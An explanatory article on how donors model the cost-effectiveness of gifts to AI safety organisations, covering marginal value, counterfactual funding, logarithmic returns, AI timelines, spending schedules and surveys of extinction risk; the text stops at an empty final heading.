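# Quantitative models for dividing donations among AI safety organisations

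## What a donor's model has to calculate

AI safety is work to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence does great harm. Nonprofit organisations do part of that work, and private donors pay for much of it. A quantitative donation model estimates how much good a gift to one such organisation would do, so that a donor can compare it with a gift to another. Most of the models concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can directly observe a donation preventing such a catastrophe, so modellers build their estimates from smaller quantities that they can count, survey or guess.

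A donor might have $100,000 to divide among three organisations. A technical research group studies how to detect deception in language models, a policy campaign wants a law that makes AI companies submit to outside testing, and a training programme trains mathematicians and programmers as safety researchers. They produce papers, meetings with legislators and graduates respectively, and someone has to construct a common measure of value before the donor can compare these outputs.

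None of the three can promise a result, either. The campaign will probably fail to get its law, but its small chance of success may be worth more than a near-certain paper. Models therefore compare expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 1% chance of something worth 1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10.

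### The next dollar

A donor's model has to calculate the marginal value of each organisation, which is the good done by the next dollar or researcher. Dividing what an organisation has achieved by what it has spent gives only the average value of its past spending.

GiveWell (2021), an evaluator of global health charities, explains the difference with a made-up case about malaria nets. A charity can spend $1 million where malaria is worst and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. It can then spend $2 million where malaria is milder and save 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole $3 million is about $6,700 per life, but no donation saves lives at that price. A donor who gives after the first $1 million has come in pays $8,000 per life.

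The donor's $100,000 can likewise achieve less than the average of an organisation's past spending. The research group may owe its reputation to one paper by researchers it already employs, and it would spend the new money on computing time. The training programme has already admitted its strongest applicants, so an extra place would go to someone it would otherwise have turned down. Extra money can also achieve more than the average. A campaign with six organisers and no lawyer might gain more from hiring a lawyer than it did from any of the organisers.

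A track record is still evidence about the people involved, though often weak evidence. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that compares doing good to mining for gold, points out that when a few places hold most of the gold, digging in five random spots gives a poor estimate of how much there is. Most likely all five are empty, and occasionally one is so rich that the estimate is far too high. Judging a research group by five finished projects is difficult for much the same reason.

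GiveWell deals with this by assessing the cost-effectiveness of particular uses of money rather than whole organisations. It estimated that one charity's malaria-medicine programme was roughly twice as cost-effective in Burkina Faso as in Chad, a difference that a single figure for the charity would have hidden. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent is to ask each organisation what it would do with more money. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money or careers, runs a thread called *Marginal funding* where projects answer that question, though their answers may be biased because they want the money.

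### The equation, one factor at a time

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

Let *P* be the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if the donor does nothing. Say it is 10 percent.

The model multiplies the probability of catastrophe by *s*, the share of that risk that one more unit of work removes. Suppose the probability is 0.1, the unit is one year of a competent researcher's time, and such a year removes one hundred-thousandth of the risk. The year then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

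Where could a number like one hundred-thousandth come from? Cotton-Barratt splits the value of a little extra work into terms that are easier to think about:

> value of one more unit of work = (value of solving one more percent of the problem) × (percent of the problem solved by one percent more work) × (percent by which one unit increases the total work)

Cotton-Barratt calls these scale, tractability and uncrowdedness. Tractability here means the share of the risk removed by a given increase in work, and modellers often state it per doubling of the total. Suppose one percent more work removes 0.01 percent of the risk, and the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year. One more researcher-year is a 0.1 percent increase, so it removes 0.001 percent of the risk, which is the one hundred-thousandth above. If the field did 2,000 researcher-years a year, one more would remove half as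 much, provided tractability stayed constant. This is the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of work adds the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt also reached nearly the same product from a formal model built for a different purpose, and sees it as an advantage of that model that it offers a way to quantify tractability.

The next quantity, *c*, is the work that the organisation adds per dollar. If a researcher-year at the technical group costs $200,000 with overheads, $100,000 buys half a researcher-year. If the group's researchers are twice as productive as the reference researcher, that half is equivalent to one full reference researcher-year. For the training programme, *c* depends on how many graduates stay in research, for how long, and how many would have entered research without the programme. The campaign fits this scheme badly because its output is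 not research. A modeller can instead estimate *s* × *c* directly, as the extra probability of the law per dollar times the share of the risk that the law would remove.

For a campaign, that product can even be negative. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political spending that is too narrow and too visible mobilises opponents and could spoil the whole issue. A model that allows only positive effects leaves out this possibility.

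A donated dollar may also cost the donor more at one organisation than at another. *Stop donating to AI safety research* notes that in the United States, gifts to charities are tax-deductible but gifts to organisations that lobby freely are not. If the deduction saves the donor 30 percent of the gift, then for $100,000 after tax the donor can give about $143,000 to the research group but only $100,000 to the campaign.

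The model also needs *n*, the chance that the organisation would not have received the money from someone else. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it. If there is a 40 percent chance that another funder would have covered the same cost, *n* is 0.6. The donor's $100,000, which pays for half a researcher-year, then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 × 0.6 in a million, or three in ten million. The donor is looking for a funding gap, which is money an organisation could use well and would not otherwise receive.

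The last factor is *V*, the value of what is saved. If only the eight billion or so people now alive count, a reduction of three in ten million is worth 2,400 lives in expectation. If future generations count too, the figure grows by however many of them the donor expects there to be. Put together:

> value of the next dollar = *P* × *s* × *c* × *n* × *V*

Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one greatly reduces the total, even if the others are high. Cotton-Barratt concludes that a donor who likes an intervention but can find only a mediocre team for it may do better to look for another team.

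### Money that would have come anyway

One difficulty in estimating *n* is that a donor can easily forecast the wrong thing. A project that gets a grant may be likely to succeed partly because careful donors pick good projects. FutureSearch, a company that sells a forecasting tool, makes this point in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*. It recommends forecasting the same outcome with the donor's money and then with none of it, and taking the difference. The second forecast allows for other donors stepping in.

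If another donor does step in, that donor has less money for other uses. GiveWell calls this kind of displacement "funging", from fungibility. In its example, GiveWell has $15 million to allocate and two good uses for it: vitamin A supplements, which need $5 million and rank first, and malaria nets, which need $20 million. If somebody gives $50 for supplements, GiveWell needs $50 less to fill that gap and moves $50 to the nets, so the gift ends up buying nets.

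The basic equation treats displaced money as worthless, which is too harsh. A fuller version reads:

> effect = *n* × (marginal value here) + (1 − *n*) × (marginal value where the displaced money goes)

If *n* is 0.6 and displaced money does half as much good as money at the chosen organisation, the gift is worth 80 percent of its face value rather than 60. If displaced money does more good than money at the chosen organisation, the gift is worth more than its face value.

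These chances also shift with the field's income. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next large sums for AI safety to the stock-market listings of AI companies, and Anthropic has since listed, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). A gap that looked permanent in the spring may have several willing donors by winter. But if two donors each expect the other to pay, both set *n* low and hold back, and the organisation gets nothing. That is one reason to take seriously the advice in a section heading of *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) not to think only on the margin.

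### What cancels

A donor who has already chosen AI safety only needs to know which organisation does more, so a ratio is enough. Dividing the research group's equation by the training programme's cancels any factor with the same value in both.

When both organisations are trying to prevent the same catastrophe, the value of the future, *V*, cancels out because it multiplies both sides equally, whether it stands for eight billion lives or many more. Two donors with opposite views about future generations can therefore agree on the ranking. The total risk, *P*, often cancels out too. If the two organisations add to the same body of research, *s* also cancels out, leaving only work per dollar and the chance that someone else would have paid. Comparing the campaign with either of them requires *s* again.

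*P* does not cancel if the organisations address different dangers, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals and people who use AI to build weapons. Each danger then needs its own probability. The model also has to account for timing, because a graduate who needs three years to become useful contributes nothing to preventing a catastrophe that happens in two.

A subtler error is to cancel *P* too early when the size of the risk is uncertain and related to what would help. A donor might consider two worlds equally likely, one where safe AI is easy to build and the risk is 2 percent, and one where it is hard and the risk is 50 percent. A gift to the research group removes three millionths of the risk in the easy world and one millionth in the hard world. A gift to the campaign removes one millionth in the easy world and two millionths in the hard one. Averaging these fractions favours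 the group, which removes two millionths of the risk, over the campaign, which removes one and a half. However, removing a given fraction of a 50 percent risk lowers the probability of catastrophe 25 times as much as removing the same fraction of a 2 percent risk. Weighting each world by its risk therefore favours the campaign, which lowers that probability by 0.51 in a million, compared with 0.28 for the group.

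*V* no longer cancels when the aims differ. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) considers work to make advanced AI good for animals. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an AI aligned with human wishes treats animals well. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it does not, yet this work gets much less than 20 percent as much funding as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, the next dollar does more good when spent on the animal work. This conclusion also depends on how bad a future that is good for people and terrible for animals would be, compared with no future at all, and that judgement does not cancel. When a donor compares AI safety with malaria nets, none of the terms cancel.

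### GiveWell's inputs and this field's

GiveWell's calculation has nearly the same structure, but its numbers come from different sources. Its *How we work, #1* (2023) describes the calculation as the cost per person reached, the size of the burden and the programme's effect on that burden, with further questions about what other funders would have done.

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a $1 million grant in Uganda protects about 45,000 more children under five with nets for two years, at $22.15 per child. Malaria and associated causes kill 0.64 percent of unprotected children each year, and nets reduce that by 51 percent. The grant therefore averts roughly 290 deaths, at about $3,400 each. Adjusting for other benefits and for displaced money brings the figure to about $5,000. Across the places where it funds nets, GiveWell sees a 20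 to 60 percent chance that other funders would have replaced its money, and it lowers its cost-effectiveness estimates by 15 to 40 percent to account for this. The reduction is smaller than the chance of replacement, as one would expect if the displaced money still does some good elsewhere.

The mortality figure comes mainly from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates causes of death around the world. The effect of nets comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, 23 by GiveWell's count. The answer is still uncertain. Raising the Ugandan death rate from 0.3 to 0.9 percent raises the programme's estimated value from 8 to 21 times that of handing out cash, GiveWell's benchmark. The trials are about 30 years old, and GiveWell acknowledges in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* that more people may now get nets from other sources than it had assumed. But a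 new household survey can correct that kind of mistake.

No survey can do the same for *P* or *s* in AI safety. The catastrophe has not happened, so there is no death rate to look up, and there is no control group. Comparing organisations within the field helps, since it often removes *P* and always removes *V* where the aims are the same. An organisation's accounts and its graduates' careers provide evidence about *c*, and other funders' behaviour provides evidence about *n*. There is no comparable evidence for *s*, although the choice between a campaign and a research group depends heavily on it.

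In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for public estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation lowers extinction risk by so much". Practitioners replied that AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, for reasons ranging from slow feedback to disagreement over basic assumptions. They could point to a set of cost-effectiveness models that the forecaster Nuño Sempere built in 2021, and to Longview Philanthropy, which uses its own estimates in advising donors who give more than $100,000 a year. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks) announced a public database for donors with $100,000 or more and invoked GiveWell in its pitch. The database's guidance consists of experienced reviewers' picks and their explanations.

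People who have built models anyway have used whatever inputs were available. They take the form of *s* from theories of how research progresses, and values for *P*, and sometimes for *s*, from surveys of researchers. Head counts and budgets show how crowded the field is and where money is short. Modellers can work out *c* from the records of training and outreach programmes. Some funders ask experts to score organisations directly, which combines all the factors into one judgement, often a hurried one. Zvi, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, reports having had no time to investigate every promising application seriously. Forecasters estimate what a grant will change before it is made, and reviewers later assess its actual effects. Because a different guess about one input can reverse a ranking, some modellers run the same calculation many times with different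 inputs.

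## Theory: how returns fall as more work is done

Theory suggests how *s*, the share of the risk that one more unit of work removes, shrinks as a field grows, but it cannot determine the size of *s*. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, and the argument for it starts from the premise that we don't know how hard the problem is.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt worked out what to expect from extra work on a problem whose cost nobody can estimate even to an order of magnitude. Examples are building an economical fusion reactor and writing a precise description of human values. By contrast, a planner could estimate fairly well what it would cost to give every child a laptop.

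The derivation assumes that a problem is solved completely once the work done reaches its difficulty, *D*, and that any less work achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for whether someone is uncertain enough about *D* is that they assign no more than 30 percent probability to any tenfold range. The argument therefore doesn't apply to someone who is 90 percent sure that a problem needs between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years.

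On a scale where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten, such uncertain belief makes a low, wide hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty, *a*, to the highest, *b*. Inside the box, *D* is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. After *x* units of work, the chance of having solved the problem equals the fraction of the box that the work has covered:

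> chance of success = log(*x*/*a*) ÷ log(*b*/*a*)

Suppose *a* is 100 researcher-years and *b* is a million. The box then contains four tenfold ranges, with a quarter of the belief in each. The chance of success is 25 percent after 1,000 researcher-years, 50 percent after 10,000 and 75 percent after 100,000. Every doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes another 1,000 researcher-years or another 50,000.

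The slope of this curve is the chance that the next unit of work solves the problem:

> marginal chance of success = *k*/*x*, where *k* = 1/ln(*b*/*a*)

In the example, *k* is about 0.11. The next researcher-year has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of being decisive after 1,000 researcher-years of work, and about a 1 in 92,000 chance after 10,000.

An extra researcher-year makes the difference only if *D* lies between the total work done without it and the total with it. The right *x* is therefore the total the field will have reached when people need the answer. If safety researchers have done 1,000 researcher-years of work so far and will have done 10,000 by the time dangerous AI arrives, the donor should set *x* to 10,000.

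After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, the easiest cases are ruled out, and the chance that the next researcher-year brings a solution rises slightly, from one in 9,200 to one in 6,900. Someone with no idea of the scale might instead use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases. This gives nearly the same formula, with the marginal chance equal to a constant divided by *x*.

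The constant *k* is not very sensitive to guesses about a problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt writes it as *p*/ln(*b*/*x*), where *x* is the current total and *p* is the probability of success before the total reaches *b*. A donor who sees an even chance of success before the total has grown a hundredfold gets a *k* of 0.11, while one who sees an even chance only by ten-thousandfold growth gets 0.054. Their guesses about difficulty differ by a factor of a hundred, but their estimates of the value of the next researcher-year differ by a factor of two. A hundredfold error in *x* changes the estimate a hundredfold. The constant does become very small for problems that are probably impossible, like perpetual motion, or certain to take very long, like sending people to other stars.

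A 2015 online calculator for AI safety uses this theory, which also allows quick estimates in other fields. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and an even chance of success before total spending grows a hundredfold. On these figures, an extra dollar brings the solution forward slightly and returns about $22 to society.

### Many problems in one field

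AI safety consists of many problems, and solving some is worth something even if others remain. Cotton-Barratt argues that the combined returns from work on these problems follow the same curve. This assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single problem dwarfs the rest.

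If ten problems take one researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100, researchers who start with the easiest will finish the first group in 10 researcher-years, the second in another 100 and the third in another 1,000. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before but yields the same number of solutions, so returns are again logarithmic.

Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they work on everything at once with equal effort. His spreadsheet test had 100 equally valuable problems, each 1.05 times as hard as the one before. Between 200 and 1,000 units of work, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems,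 covering a wider range of difficulty, that factor was 1.9. The results differ from a logarithmic curve because the researchers run out of problems and concentrate on the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since research tends to raise new questions.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws evidence from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Resources that grow exponentially double at regular intervals, so a steady rate of discovery implies the same number of discoveries per doubling. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. Measured quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm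 of consumption.

These cases fit the theory, but steady progress alongside growing budgets is weak evidence for it. The same pattern would appear if progress depended only on time and not on money. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug figures may have other causes. The evidence is weakest for young fields like AI safety. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Under a square-root relation, a field must grow fourfold before the value of the next researcher halves. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

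### Work for early AI and work for late AI

Advanced AI may come early or late, and different work helps in each case. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used logarithmic returns to compare them. *S*, for soon, is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, which means by 2035. *L*, for later, is the same problem if it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of a little more work on either, *v*, is the probability of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Dividing one by the other gives:

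> *v(S)/v(L)* = [*p(S)/p(L)*] × [*n(S)/n(L)*] × [*r(L)/r(S)*]

- *p(S)/p(L)* is the probability of early AI divided by the probability of late AI.
- *n(S)/n(L)* compares how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Researchers can guess better what a nearby system will need than what a distant one will, which pushes this ratio above 1.
- *r(L)/r(S)* is the total work that the late problem will have received if AI comes late, divided by the total that the early problem will have received if AI comes early. The later total goes on top because marginal value falls as one over the total.

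Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They considered early AI less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but in the model extra work for early AI is still about three times as valuable as extra work for late AI. If AI comes late, many more people will have decades to work on the problem, so an extra contribution today will be a small part of the total.

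This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If a gift raises the total to date by 1 percent, the total stays 1 percent higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns, 1 percent more work adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the long wait for late AI no longer counts against it. Only the work done so far, *h*, still matters:

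> *v(S)/v(L)* = [*p(S)/p(L)*] × [*h(L)/h(S)*]

The median for *h(L)/h(S)* was 3, so the product is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work for late AI now comes out about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and noted that the growth model is unrealistic in ways that favour late AI, since growth in attention must eventually level off.

The medians hide wide disagreement:

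| Ratio | Median | Range | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p(S)/p(L)* | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 8 |
| *n(S)/n(L)* | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 5 |
| *r(L)/r(S)* | 10 | 1.4 to 30 | 5 |
| *h(L)/h(S)* | 3 | 1 to 10 | 5 |

The direct-work model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. Few people would choose all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt found that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion. A project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, proposed to improve the estimates, partly by checking how well people had predicted the right preparations for past challenges.

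When the total amount of work *r* is uncertain, the value of an extra researcher-year depends on the average of 1/*r*. Suppose a problem will receive either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average total is 5,050, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 200, because most of its expected value comes from the case in which the problem receives only 100.

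Eleven of the 20 years that counted as "soon" have passed, and many forecasters expect advanced AI within the remaining nine. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again. At the later end of the range, *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

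If early AI is now twice as likely as late AI and the other medians are unchanged, the direct-work model favours early AI by a factor of 30 (2 × 1.5 × 10) and the growth model by a factor of 6. Both would still favour early AI if it were half as likely as late AI. But the other ratios have probably changed too. The 2015 researchers thought that past work had mostly served the late problem. Much of the work since then has been on the language models of the day, so *h(L)/h(S)* may have fallen well below 1. At 0.1, the growth model would again favour late AI, by a factor of five, even with early AI twice as likely.

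The 2015 comparison also assumes that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would have happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops that assumption. Its two authors separately estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover if AI research became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated the 2035 case highest. One valued it 1.3 times as highly as the 2027 case and the other 1.5 times, although their absolute figures differed by a factor of four or five. Faster arrival raises the danger that a small group seizes power, while later arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence. The authors warn that estimates made on another day could have reversed the order.

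Forethought's distinction between labour and money is more useful for donors. An experienced researcher can start on the early problem immediately, but money first has to be turned into staff and projects, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years. Forethought therefore concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. Within that range, it recommends aiming direct work at the shorter timelines and funding at the longer ones.

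### Dividing a budget between areas

If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar in an area is the area's promise (its tractability combined with the value of success) divided by its total funding. A donor should give to the area where the next dollar is worth most until it is worth no more there than in the next-best area. After that, the donor should divide donations so that the next dollar is worth the same in each area they fund.

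Suppose technical research will receive $90 million and policy work $30 million, and the two are equally promising. The next dollar does three times as much good in policy as in research. A donor with $10 million should give all of it to policy, which will still be the smaller area afterwards. A donor with $100 million should give $80 million to policy and $20 million to research, bringing both areas to $110 million. If policy were half as promising as research, its next dollar would still do one and a half times as much good, and it would keep its advantage until its total reached $45 million.

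A $100,000 donation is too small to change either area's total noticeably, so according to the theory, the donor does the most good by giving it all to the better area. This holds even if the donor is unsure which area is better, provided they care only about expected value.

The rule favours the less funded of two equally promising areas, but it is easy to abuse. A fundraiser can make almost any project look neglected by defining its area narrowly enough. If a field with $100 million of work is split into ten equal parts, each part has only $10 million, but success in one part is worth only a tenth as much as success in the whole field, so the value of a gift stays the same. A donor who divides the funding by ten but not the benefit will overstate that value tenfold. Other donors may also have passed over an area because it is less promising.

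### Steeper and flatter curves

The most common alternative is isoelastic returns, where the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*x*^η. An exponent η of 1 gives logarithmic returns, and 0.5 gives the square-root relation. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell, whose large health programmes can absorb more money before their value drops.

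The choice of exponent affects every result so far. The table applies four exponents to the 2015 comparison, using its median inputs, and to two areas of work, one twice as promising as the other.

| Exponent η | Value of the next dollar in an area with a tenth of the work | Early AI work relative to late | Best ratio of totals if one area is twice as promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 2.4 times as high | 0.8 | 6.3 to 1 |
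| 0.5 (square root) | 3.2 times as high | 1.0 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10 times as high | 3.3 | 2 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 10 | 1.6 to 1 |

The case for early AI in the direct-work model disappears if returns follow the square-root relation that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields. The faster returns fall, the more it matters to pick a neglected area rather than the most promising one.

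The exponent depends on how many opportunities of each quality exist. If the amount of money that can be spent at cost-effectiveness *q* falls as 1/*q*², and donors take the best opportunities first, returns are logarithmic. If it falls faster, so that excellent opportunities are rarer relative to mediocre ones, η is below 1. In the comments on that post, Cotton-Barratt still leans towards the logarithmic curve for research breakthroughs but grants that a flatter one may fit a funder, because anyone who advertises money will find plenty of mediocre research to buy. Another commenter points out that an exponent of 1 or more makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. The logarithmic curve therefore cannot hold at the start of a field.

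Returns can also depart from this pattern when something is known about a task's difficulty. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a predictable part of the task requires 1,000 units of effort, so no smaller effort can succeed. For example, a campaign may need offices in 20 states before it can pass a law. Below the minimum, the next dollar does nothing by itself, and the less funded of two such campaigns may be the worse choice. In another example, a slow but certain method requires 100,000 units. Returns are roughly logarithmic while people look for a shortcut, and the chance of success then jumps at 100,000.

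Difficulty may also lie within a narrow range. If experts know that a problem will take between 8,000 and 12,000 researcher-years, a researcher-year added at 10,000 is about 23 times as likely to be decisive as in the earlier example, with its range of 100 to a million. If the field will do only 5,000 researcher-years before the deadline, an added researcher-year has no chance of solving the problem. A donor who treats a best guess of the difficulty as certain can greatly overestimate the value of the final work towards a solution, or wrongly dismiss it as worthless.

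More money cannot speed up some kinds of work. Five year-long experiments take five years on any budget if each depends on the one before. If AI arrives in three years, they won't be finished in time, however much donors give. The value of a donation to such work therefore depends on whether it lets the sequence start earlier.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), which concerns government budgets, uses a very different curve. It assumes that each equal increment of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, and that some risk can't be removed at any level of spending. In the baseline, half of the risk is removable, and spending one year's entire GDP removes half of that portion. Jones finds it worth spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. On this curve, the value of the next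 dollar hardly changes while spending is a tiny share of GDP. Doubling a field's spending from 0.01 to 0.02 percent of GDP would barely reduce that value, whereas under logarithmic returns it would halve it. Jones chose the curve for a different question and had no data to fit it, but it shows that the bonus for neglected areas comes from the logarithmic assumption.

### Spending now or later

Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model counts only the total work done by the deadline, so a dollar spent this year is worth as much as one spent next year. Timing matters, however, if danger builds up along the way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research during 18 months of rapid progress. Safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so knowledge acquired early protects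 more of the period. In the baseline scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These figures depend on an assumed scenario and concern a company's computing power over months, but the same reason to act early applies to a donor planning over years.

Saving has advantages too, because invested money grows. In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model that weighs saving against spending sooner. It assumes that a single funder controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion at the start. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, so spending faster buys less research per dollar. Influence fades, with a half-life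 of under three years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of safe AI follows an S-shaped curve in preparedness, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The model searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest overall probability of safe AI, given the user's beliefs about when AI will arrive.

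The best schedules mostly called for spending between 5 and 35 percent of the money each year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 percent. The highest rate, about 35 percent, was for a hard safety problem and a median AI arrival date of 2030. With an equally hard problem and a median of 2050, the rate was 5 to 7 percent. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39 percent in one of the 2030 cases and by less than 2 percent in the hard 2050 case. The timing of spending therefore matters much more to someone who expects AI soon.

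The S-shaped curve explains some results that logarithmic returns would not produce. A funder with a tenth of the money does best to save at first, because spending on the flat early part of the curve achieves little, while a rich funder can spend enough to reach the steep part immediately. The two modellers also found that it is better to spend faster when research must be done in sequence, and also when many teams can work in parallel. They had not expected the result for sequential research and planned to look into it.

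These rates depend on about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. When Cook varied nearly all of them at once in a small number of simulations, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 percent a year. More than half of the wealth behind the starting estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The model assumes an endless supply of projects of slowly declining quality. One commenter suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for example by giving the funders a reputation for waste.

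A commenter who had modelled the same problem raised a more basic objection to treating all funders as one. A single funder can look for the best spending schedule, but a funder who controls only part of the budget has to predict how the others will respond. This turns the problem into a game, and games quickly become unsolvable as modellers add realistic detail. The commenter thought the general approach was sound but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a last-minute warning depended on whether the user measured money in dollars or in millions. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending, and that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as one.

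Suppose a large funder wants the field to spend $100 million this year and holds another $100 million in reserve. A smaller donor believes AI is close, so gives $10 million now. If the large funder responds by spending $90 million and saving $10 million more, the field still spends $100 million this year. The donor has in effect added $10 million to the reserve, the opposite of what they intended. If the large funder does not respond, this year's spending rises by the full $10 million.

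Displacement between areas, which GiveWell calls funging, reduces the effect of a small donor's choice in the same way. A donor who agrees with the large funder's priorities gains little from choosing policy over research. The choice matters more where the large funder will not or cannot adjust its giving. For example, a funder that gives nothing to political campaigns has no money there to withdraw.

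## Surveys on the size of the risk and the value of safety work

The theory of returns does not give values for *P*, the probability of catastrophe, or for tractability, the share of that risk that a doubling of work removes. Modellers get both by asking people for estimates. Thousands of researchers and forecasters have estimated *P*, but the estimates of tractability come from a few individuals.

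### The tournament and the researcher survey

Many estimates of *P* date from 2022 and 2023. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on various dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median domain expert put it at 3 percent.

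The organisers had hoped for agreement, and participants worked in teams, argued with each other and competed for cash prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the two groups still did not converge. The prizes could not help much with the main question, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Individuals differed far more than the medians suggest. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers on AI extinction ranged from about one in a million, or less, to 37 percent.

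The other common source is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the long-run effect on humanity of machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was about 9 percent.

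The researchers also answered one of three versions of a more specific question. In the plainest version, they estimated the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was also 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4 percent. Another version counted only catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10 percent. That median is higher than the plainest version's, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so a gap of this size between medians may come from the wording alone.

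Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 15 percent of about 20,000 people took part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people with no considered view. AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough. It surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the *FAQ* in 2025.

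### Newer panels

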